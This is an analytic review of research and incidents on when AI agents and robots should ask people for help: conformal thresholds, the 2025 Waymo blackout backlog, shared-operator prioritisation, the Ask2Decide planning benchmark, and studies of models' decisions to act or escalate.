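KnowNo applies one threshold to every task, however serious a mistake would be. With a threshold of 0.30, a robot that gives a probability of 0.72 to the plastic bowl and 0.25 to the metal one will act without asking, despite estimating about a one in four chance of choosing the wrong bowl. It would do the same for two drawers with those probabilities. The basic cost rule would favour asking about the bowl but might favour guessing the drawer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating decisions separately when some failures are more serious than others.

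*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a method in which an assistant estimates the value of an answer and asks only if that value exceeds the burden of asking. In tests, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a mistake afterwards, it often calculated that asking first was not worthwhile. But REVOIR relies on the model's own estimates of burdens and probabilities, and it does not guarantee an error rate as KnowNo does.

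### Facts that the planner has not considered

All these methods measure uncertainty among possibilities that the planner has considered. Suppose the only bowl on the counter is plastic, and the user knows that the microwave started sparking this morning. The model gives microwaving the bowl a score of 0.95 and no other option passes the threshold, so the robot goes ahead without asking for help. The instruction was clear, but the robot didn't know about the sparking. Dispatchers often know facts like this that are missing from a route planner's records.

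Ren and colleagues include the fifth choice, "an option not listed here", in case the right option is missing from the list. If that choice passes the threshold and is correct, the user can tell the robot what to do instead. This helps when the model's input indicates that the right option may be missing, as with a request that none of the four steps would fulfil. Nothing in the input indicates that the microwave is sparking, because the description of the kitchen is the same as on any other day.

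Calibration can account for hidden facts only by making the robot ask about nearly everything. In the example with ten calibration tasks, suppose hidden facts had made "not listed" the right answer in the two tasks where the model was most confident, and the model had given that answer a probability of 0.02 both times. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.02. The robot would then ask about clear instructions too, because its inputs don't show which tasks have a hidden fact.

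If only one of the ten tasks had involved a hidden fact, the threshold would be 0.10. The robot could then miss every hidden fact and still keep its failures within the permitted 20%. If the people who label the calibration tasks don't know the hidden facts either, they will record some of the robot's mistakes as correct answers.

A longer list of options does not solve this. Wang and colleagues' planner chooses from every valid combination of the robot's skills and the objects around it, so the right action, leaving the microwave alone, is always on the list, but the model still has no basis for ranking that action above the others.

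A similar difficulty arises with open-ended questions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the chance that the model has not yet produced the right answer, and can add a catch-all label to the prediction set to cover that case. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tested this kind of estimate with a fixed number of generated answers. In 24 of 29 test conditions, the procedure added the catch-all label to every set, which raised the formal coverage without producing any more correct answers. In those conditions, a robot that asked for help whenever its set included the label would ask about every task.

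## Robotaxis in the 2025 San Francisco blackout

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a user answers whenever the robot asks. A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so robotaxi companies employ remote staff who answer questions from a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Waymo says its staff received more questions than they could answer promptly.

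### Who drives and what the remote staff do

Waymo's software does the driving throughout. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the remote staff to a friend whom a quiz contestant can phone. A car sends a specific question, and a staff member looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and replies, for example by choosing a lane or proposing a path. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

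Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes it also sends staff a request to approve the move it has already chosen. The cars wait until staff respond, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo (2026) said that requests get a response in "a matter of seconds" on average. It also said that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. So the cars had a fallback for a lost connection, but apparently none for when the connection worked and staff were too busy to answer.

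In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith treats this as a reason to question how autonomous the cars are. He writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, with cars that rely on a driver to take over. A Level 4 car would keep moving safely or reach a safe stop by itself.

### The afternoon of 20 December

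The fullest public record comes from Waymo's filing and from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on the city's emergency and transport records:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | City |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
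| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later | City |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 PM | The city receives the most reports of incidents involving driverless cars | City |

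Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. These cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

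The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The city believes the true number was much higher, because its workers had more urgent work than filing reports.

People who wanted a car moved had trouble reaching the company. Emergency dispatchers spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The overload therefore hindered human takeovers as well as the handling of the cars' requests.

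A takeover can be quick if Waymo answers. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer in Austin who got into a car and drove it to a parking garage while in contact with the company. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes.

### How much the backlog explains

City records show that stopped cars delayed emergency crews, but the explanation for the stops comes mostly from Waymo. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, says that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo has not said how many requests there were or how many staff were available to answer them. At the hearing, it also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The 96% figure doesn't show this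 either, since a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 40.

The backlog is a plausible main cause of the trouble after 5 PM, but it can't explain the car that firefighters found at the substation at 2:20 PM, when Waymo says its cars were having no notable problems with dark signals. Waymo also says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion and other people's erratic driving.

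Smith offers further possibilities, which he labels as speculation. If wireless networks had failed, no advice could have reached the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout disrupted mobile networks. The cars might also have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests might have worsened the delays. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

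### How one cause overloads a shared staff

Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car when an answer takes a few seconds. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the same rule can fail for a fleet.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in an area and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a request every two hours on average, which makes 400 an hour. If the requests have unrelated causes, the hourly total will usually be within about 20 of 400 and will practically never reach 1,200, so the staff seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

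When the power fails, each moving car reaches a dark signal every four minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, or once every 20 minutes. The 800 cars send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer.

Cars that are waiting don't send new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off. With N cars waiting, the others send (800 − N)/20 requests a minute. This equals the staff's limit of 20 when N = 400. Starting with no backlog, the number waiting after t minutes is approximately

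N(t) = 400(1 − e^(−t/20)).

| Time since the overload began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car that asks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 157 | 8 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 253 | 13 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 380 | 19 minutes |
| Long run | 400 | 20 minutes |

Half the fleet ends up stationary, although each car requests help at only a fifth of the signals it meets. If the cars requested help at one signal in 20, they would send ten requests a minute and hardly wait. At one signal in two, 640 cars would be waiting, for 32 minutes each. Parking half the cars as soon as the overload began would relieve the staff as much as doubling their number. Real traffic could be worse, because a waiting car may block others that don't need help.

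The calculation also shows that if a designer applies the basic cost rule to one car at a time, it misses the delay each request causes for other cars. The first car to request help after the overload begins gets an answer almost immediately, but it uses staff time that later cars need. If the overload lasts well over an hour, that request adds about 20 minutes to the fleet's total waiting time.

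Giving each car an attention budget, as the grid competition did with its agents, would not necessarily have helped. Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two long stops each in 11 hours, so every car could have stayed within a strict budget while the fleet as a whole overwhelmed the staff.

### Deciding whose question to answer

Researchers have studied a way to share one operator among several robots, in which each robot gets a priority score and the operator helps the robot with the highest score. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that this can't always produce the best result if each robot's score depends only on its own task.

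The model has several software agents working for one person, such as a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one fact. In every period, it can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't require it, or wait. It can do any of these while a question to the person is pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, questions and answers, and a central controller tries to minimize the total.

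A single agent with no other work left does best to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask a person. It may be worth continuing to search while waiting for the answer, and withdrawing the question if the search succeeds. An agent that still has other work should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while it carries on. In one of the paper's examples, an extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but asking early is still the better policy. A robotaxi could similarly ask about a dark signal while driving towards it, and lose less time than by asking at the stop line.

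With several agents, the right order depends on who else is waiting. In another example, the person is always available and three tasks differ in urgency and in the chance that one search will find the missing fact:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for 7.36 instead of 7.65. While the person answers B, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to help C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can give the right order both times.

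Computing the best plan for many agents takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with what they call the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the lowest cost of each task if it had the person to itself, and of each pair of tasks if they shared the person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's "price":

price of i and j = V<sub>ij</sub> − V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>,

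where V is the lowest expected cost. For example, suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing but wait for answers, at costs of 4 and 1 per period. The second agent waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it then picks the questions, searches and work with the lowest expected total. An agent therefore asks only when the answer is worth the delay it imposes on the others.

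In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan, and at most 1.87% higher. Its average cost was 18% lower than if agents always asked without searching, and 29% lower than if they searched once and then asked. It was only 1.1% lower than that of a similar policy that ignored how each question affected other agents. In a separate set of simulations, that difference grew with the number of tasks sharing the person, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

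Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers while a scripted person answered their questions. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, putting a price on the person's shared attention saved 11.2% on average, though the result varied widely across the ten trials. With equally expensive searches and a person who was always available, it saved nothing.

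The model assumes that the chance of finding each missing fact is independent of the others and that each answer settles only one task. Neither assumption holds in a blackout, when hundreds of cars presumably needed much the same information. Answering requests in a better order would have reduced the harm, for instance by freeing a car that blocked an ambulance before one on a quiet street, but it would not have let staff answer more requests per minute. Telling every car at once that the power was out would have made many of the requests unnecessary.

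### Changes and further stoppages in 2026

Waymo has since adopted that approach. It wrote in its January filing that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. It has also set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in such requests, so that it can act sooner than in December, when it suspended service about an hour after the surge began. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

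Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, told Markey in a letter, which his office published with Waymo's, that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This safeguard is more general than marking blackouts because it would also work for floods or earthquakes, provided that Zoox can get its cars off the road before they need help.

The city asked state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans scaled to fleet size and to test them in exercises with local agencies. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also want additional permit requirements for large fleets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said at the time that it was writing rules on the responsiveness of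 remote drivers. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the Public Utilities Commission to address in its current rulemaking.

Waymo's cars caused gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch the city's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards. He wrote that, according to reports, the manual overrides meant for public safety workers "did not work as designed". Nobody has shown that a backlog of requests caused this gridlock, but if those reports are right, the city's own fallback also failed.

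On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) adds that state regulators had barred the fleet from California's freeways the day before, after a series of safety incidents. Five days later, the company stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 AM, ahead of the next storms. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause had no end date.

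Pausing the service in advance prevents the overload, but passengers lose it when they may need it most. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions during major events could work in the short term but not permanently, because hospital technicians and night-shift janitors still have to travel.

### Letting cars go without confirmation

The other way to reduce requests is to let cars cross more dark signals without human confirmation. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars and is now refining them for its larger fleet. Reducing the checks would leave fewer cars stopped, but people would have less chance to notice something the software has missed. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop could drive out against an officer's signal.

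Suppose, again for illustration, that the staff prevent one dangerous crossing in every 1,000 requests. If each answer normally takes 30 seconds, 1,000 cars wait a total of about eight hours for each dangerous crossing prevented. In the overload described above, each request adds about 20 minutes of waiting, so the total rises to about 330 hours, and some of the stopped cars will be in front of ambulances. A check that is clearly worthwhile on a normal day may therefore do more harm than good in a blackout, even though the dark signals are just as dangerous.

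The remote staff also make mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the error.

Cars could instead request confirmation only when they detect something besides the dark signal, such as a person standing in the intersection or a fire engine nearby. They could also pull out of the traffic lane if they got no answer within a set time, so a slow reply would do less harm.

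Outsiders can't tell how much safety Waymo gives up by dropping a check, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo is better placed to find out because it logs every exchange between its staff and its cars. It could count how often staff told a car not to cross a dark signal and look for what those intersections had in common.

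## Route and staffing planners that lack facts the dispatcher knows

A dispatcher who asks software for a route plan may know something that no camera or database contains, such as that one driver has to be back by 10:00. Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, judge scenes that the car's cameras are also recording. The planner can get the dispatcher's facts by asking good questions, without handing over control, so it has to work out what to ask before it commits to a plan.

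Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide, a benchmark they describe as ongoing work, to measure how well language models plan when an operator has facts they lack. Its 43 tasks include delivery routes, nurse rosters and crew schedules. In each task, the planner receives a short request and a set of records. The operator, either a person or another language model, has a few notes about the day that appear in neither. A separate program, the judge, has all the facts and scores every plan, but never shows the planner the score.

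The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, which are missing from the records for five kinds of reason:

- Nobody wrote the fact down. For example, the staff all know that a van holds at most 60 crates.
- Something happened today, such as a truck breaking down.
- News arrived after someone made the records, such as a large order from a hotel chain.
- A rule or price changed and nobody has entered the new one yet.
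- The record is wrong. A carer's certificate has lapsed, for instance, but the records still list her for the work.

The planner can question the operator, run an optimization solver and then submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the planner can revise it up to twice. The operator can send at most 15 messages. The planner is told in advance that only its first plan counts, which gives it good reason to ask questions before planning.

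### What a missing fact is worth

The judge gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, one that costs 20% more has a loss of 0.2, and one that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1.

A planner that doesn't know whether a fact holds faces two possible problems but has to commit to one plan. Tang and colleagues define the value of the fact as the loss of the safest plan, meaning the plan whose worse result across the two problems is as small as possible. Statisticians call this minimax regret. For a fact h, it is

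Δ<sub>h</sub> = min<sub>x</sub> max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)},

where x is a plan and ℓ is its loss. If one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the regret is 0 and the planner has no reason to ask.

In one task, the planner schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. For a planner that has only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. When a fact does nothing except rule out some plans, its regret is the proportion by which the best plan becomes more expensive. So if the shortest plan based on the records were 100 km, the shortest one with vehicle 1 back by 10:00 would be 135.3 km:

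| Plan | Loss if vehicle 1 has until 11:40 | Loss if it has until 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan based on the records, 100 km | 0 | 1 |
| Shortest plan with vehicle 1 back by 10:00, 135.3 km | 0.353 | 0 |

The longer plan is safer, because the most it can lose is 0.353.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the planner knows. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate it once for a planner that has only the records and once for a planner that knows every other hidden fact:

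| Fact in the ride task | Regret on its own | Regret once the rest is known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may take more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Once the planner knows the other facts, getting vehicle 1 back by 10:00 adds 0.7% to the distance. The 25-minute limit adds nothing on its own, because at least one of the shortest plans already meets it, but it adds 14.1% once the other facts have changed the routes. The fact about vehicle 2 sounds as important as the one about vehicle 1, but it doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. They included 95 twins alongside 131 facts that do change the best plan, so that a planner can't do well on this measure by asking about everything.

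A fact can lower the best possible profit without being useful to the planner, because it doesn't change the best plan. In a candy-blending task, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so the regret from not knowing about the change is 0. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best blend, and not knowing about it has a regret of 0.093.

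Minimax regret measures the loss from being uncertain about a fact, which can be far lower than the loss from overlooking it, so a low regret doesn't make the fact safe to ignore. The 0.007 for vehicle 1 is the loss when the planner allows for a possible earlier return. If the planner doesn't account for that possibility, it will choose the shortest plan that gets vehicle 1 back by 11:40. Nobody could carry out that plan today, so its loss is 1.

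The regret also leaves out how likely the fact is. Suppose the planner assigns a 50% chance to vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00. With only the records, the safer plan has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.353, or about 0.18, so an answer is worth up to 0.18. If the chance is 1%, the planner can use the shortest plan with an expected loss of 0.01, so an answer is worth at most 0.01. The regret is 0.353 in both cases, but if asking adds a loss of 0.05, the planner should ask only in the first case under the basic cost rule.

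Even so, a solver can calculate regret without anyone's opinion of what matters. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark that withholds 178 requirements from 100 optimization problems and labels each omission by how serious it is. The most serious label goes to conditions that can change the problem itself, such as whether a route has to end where it began. A requirement with that label matters in general, but it might not change the best plan for a particular day.

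### What the models asked about

Missing facts made first plans much worse for all four models:

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible first plans | Loss of first plan | Loss with every fact supplied | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
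| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Missing facts raised the average loss of GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model, from 0.03 to 0.60. Without those facts, about 58% of its plans were infeasible. Each infeasible plan has a loss of 1, so they account for about 0.58 of the 0.60. Its feasible plans were usually close to the best plan.

Before submitting a first plan, three of the models learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing and learned 3% of the useful facts and none of the twins. For each of the other three, the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, so the evidence that their questions target useful facts more than twins is weak.

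Even this slight preference for useful facts over twins disappeared on 17 larger tasks with many named flights, ships or clients. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still had a loss of 0.59 on these tasks when given every fact, so better answers from a dispatcher would have solved only part of its problem.

Tang and colleagues suggest that a planner could use its solver to choose questions. In the ride task, it could solve the problem again with vehicle 1 due back at 10:00, then with vehicle 2 due back at 10:40. Only the first change affects the plan, so the planner would ask about vehicle 1. But if it tested one possibility at a time, it would not ask about the 25-minute limit, which affects the plan only in combination with other facts. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 possible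 facts have more than a million combinations. The planner also has to generate a possibility before it can test it.

Planners improved a lot after a rejection, especially on small tasks. On the eight easiest tasks, three of the models ended with a loss of 0.01 or less. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing, improved considerably, because a rejection reveals that something about that day is unusual. The final score is therefore a poor measure of how well a planner asks questions. In a real depot, the operator may not see the mistake until the driver has left, which is a good reason to judge planners by their first plan.

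### Why people who know a fact may not supply it

Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, participants rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. When a language model with a simple prompt played the operator, it left out the fact in only 7% of such replies.

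Noticing that a plan is wrong is easier than explaining why. If the planner sends vehicle 1 on a route that ends at 11:00, the operator can reply that this won't work and think she has answered. The planner then has to guess whether the problem is the vehicle, the passenger or the road. In the study, the website could also show participants whether a plan would fail, so they could reject it without working out which of their notes it conflicted with.

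A dispatcher may also not realise that the planner lacks a fact. Everyone at her depot knows how many crates a van holds, so she has no reason to mention it. The planner may not reveal the gap either. Ge and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a courier must return to the start of the route. If the model never states this assumption, nothing prompts the user to correct it. The planner therefore gets the information an operator holds only if it asks about the right thing or the operator notices what it has missed.

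Despite the participants' incomplete replies, their final plans were infeasible only slightly more often than those made with the simple simulated operator (7.6% of sessions compared with 6.1% of runs). First plans were better with people, at 33% infeasible compared with 49%, perhaps partly because people gave slightly more facts per reply. So the simulated operator was apparently less helpful than people before the first plan and more helpful after it.

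Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic simulated operator, CalOp, from the recorded sessions. CalOp picks a type of reply according to how often people gave it, chooses which facts to include, and then writes the message at a typical human length. When the plan was wrong, 48% of CalOp's replies left out the fact needed to correct it. Across 11 measures of how people reply, CalOp differed from the participants about half as much, on average, as the simple operator did.

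The results for the four models all come from runs with CalOp, which may make planners look worse than they would with real dispatchers. Tang and colleagues checked that final plans were about as good with CalOp as with people, but the benchmark's main score is for first plans. DeepSeek's first plans were infeasible in 33% of sessions with people and on 16 of 24 tasks (67%) with CalOp. The 24 tasks included all 22 from the human study. However, the two tests used different solvers, and CalOp enforced the rules on questions more strictly, so the change of operator may not explain the whole difference.

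Studies of customer-service agents have found larger problems with simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which gave more details at the start and complained less when the agent made mistakes. A prompt describing how real customers behave made one simulator more like people in some ways but less like them overall.

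Simulated tests can also underestimate an agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent succeeded 31% of the time with Americans on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. They had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so bad luck in those runs probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%). A planner that works well with one dispatcher may therefore do worse with another who phrases the same facts differently.

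### What the benchmark leaves out

Ask2Decide's operators answer only questions about specific objects. If the planner asks whether there are any other constraints, the operator reveals nothing, because otherwise one question could reveal every note. This rule makes it possible to measure whether planners ask about the right things, but it also prevents operators from volunteering the facts at the start, which may be the simplest solution. When the operator did give all the facts in the first message, DeepSeek's first plans were infeasible on only one or two of 24 tasks. A company could get some of that benefit by having dispatchers list anything unusual about that day's work before the planner starts.

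Such a list would be less complete in practice, because a dispatcher has to remember the relevant facts among everything else she knows, whereas the participants had them all in front of them. Tang and colleagues gave the participants notes and hints to make up for their lack of expertise, and it is unclear whether experts would explain their objections more often or less. The study did not include the ride-planning task. In the main test, each model attempted each task only once. The scores also don't account for the operator's time, so using all 15 messages doesn't lower a planner's score.

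The hidden facts are also unusually easy to communicate, since each fits in one sentence about one object. Much of what delivery drivers know is harder to put into words. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) explains that expert drivers often depart from the fastest or shortest route because of things like good parking spots, narrow streets and slow traffic. A driver might struggle to list everything she considers, but her past routes contain evidence of it.

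Inverse optimization starts with the decisions people made and looks for a goal that would make those decisions the best ones. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) applies the method to routes that Amazon's drivers took, using 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. The drivers tended to finish the stops in one zone before moving to the next. A model that learned such rules predicted new routes better than one that learned only the cost of travel between stops. This doesn't show that the drivers' routes are better, however, and past routes contain no information about a road that closed this morning.

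### Warehouse managers who override the staffing plan

A similar dispute over what managers know has arisen in some of Amazon's American warehouses, where software recommends how many workers each area needs. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which relays internal documents and messages seen by Business Insider, reports that managers repeatedly overrode the software and that one asked engineers to switch it off at once and let him explain later. Managers complained that it moved workers away when package numbers fell briefly, though work might pick up again within minutes. Another complaint was that it ignored differences between workers, such as who is physically suited to chasing packages.

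Amazon's documents contain a reasonable argument against letting managers keep changing the software's plans, which is that the company then can't measure how accurate the software is.

BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon plans stricter controls to reduce these overrides. Amazon replied that it is testing the software at only a few sites and that managers still make the final decisions.

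Neither side has published evidence that its staffing plans work better. The managers may be right, but most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm also relied on their own judgement, and their overrides were no better than chance. Amazon could test some of the complaints by checking its package counts to see how often work picks up again after a brief fall. If this is common, the software could learn to wait. If Amazon blocks overrides, it will get a cleaner measure of the software but lose whatever the managers know. It could instead let managers enter the fact behind each override so the software can use it next time.

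### Deciding whether to act or escalate

When a planner can't find the right question to ask, or the answer would not be enough, it has to either act or hand over the whole decision. *Act or Escalate?* tests how language models make this choice. A model makes a yes-or-no prediction, then either acts on it or escalates to a person. Under the threshold given earlier, it should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost.

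If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act when that chance is as low as 65%. At 65%, the expected loss from acting is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the loss from escalating.

The researchers used records of real human decisions and behaviour for five tasks:

- whether a guest will keep or cancel a hotel booking
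- whether a lender approved a loan application
- whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic
- which of two films a user rated more highly
- which group of people an autonomous vehicle should save in a fatal accident

The last task was a side test because ethical dilemmas are not typical work for an agent. Each task defines the right answer as whatever the person did or preferred, so escalating always produces the right answer. In the loan task, a model that disagrees with a lender's bad decision counts as wrong.

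In the main tests, each prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By varying the accuracy in the hint, the researchers could estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time. The table below adds the cost ratio that would make this point the best threshold:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost of an error relative to escalating |
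|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite ratio |

These prompts did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from a cautious agent to a bold one without changing its instructions. Neither size nor model family predicted whether a model would be cautious or bold.

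The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Across 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, the models were overconfident in 66%. Their self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while their true accuracy averaged 75–80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that a model treats its own confidence just as it treats a stated accuracy, which may not be true.

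### What prompting and training changed

With an error costing four times as much as escalating, the researchers tested whether instructions could bring two models closer to the 75% threshold. They told the models the cost ratio, gave them more opportunity to reason, or did both. The share of correct choices between acting and escalating was as follows:

| Model | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
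|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes, probably because it had to have the costs and work through the calculation. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked better still. The researchers trained it on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly 98–100% of the time, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

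The hint supplies the hardest part of the calculation, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Training had taught the model the cost rule but not how to judge its own reliability. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time across all the cost ratios, because very high ratios favour escalating at almost any accuracy. At a ratio of four, where accuracy matters most, it was right only 48–68% of the time.

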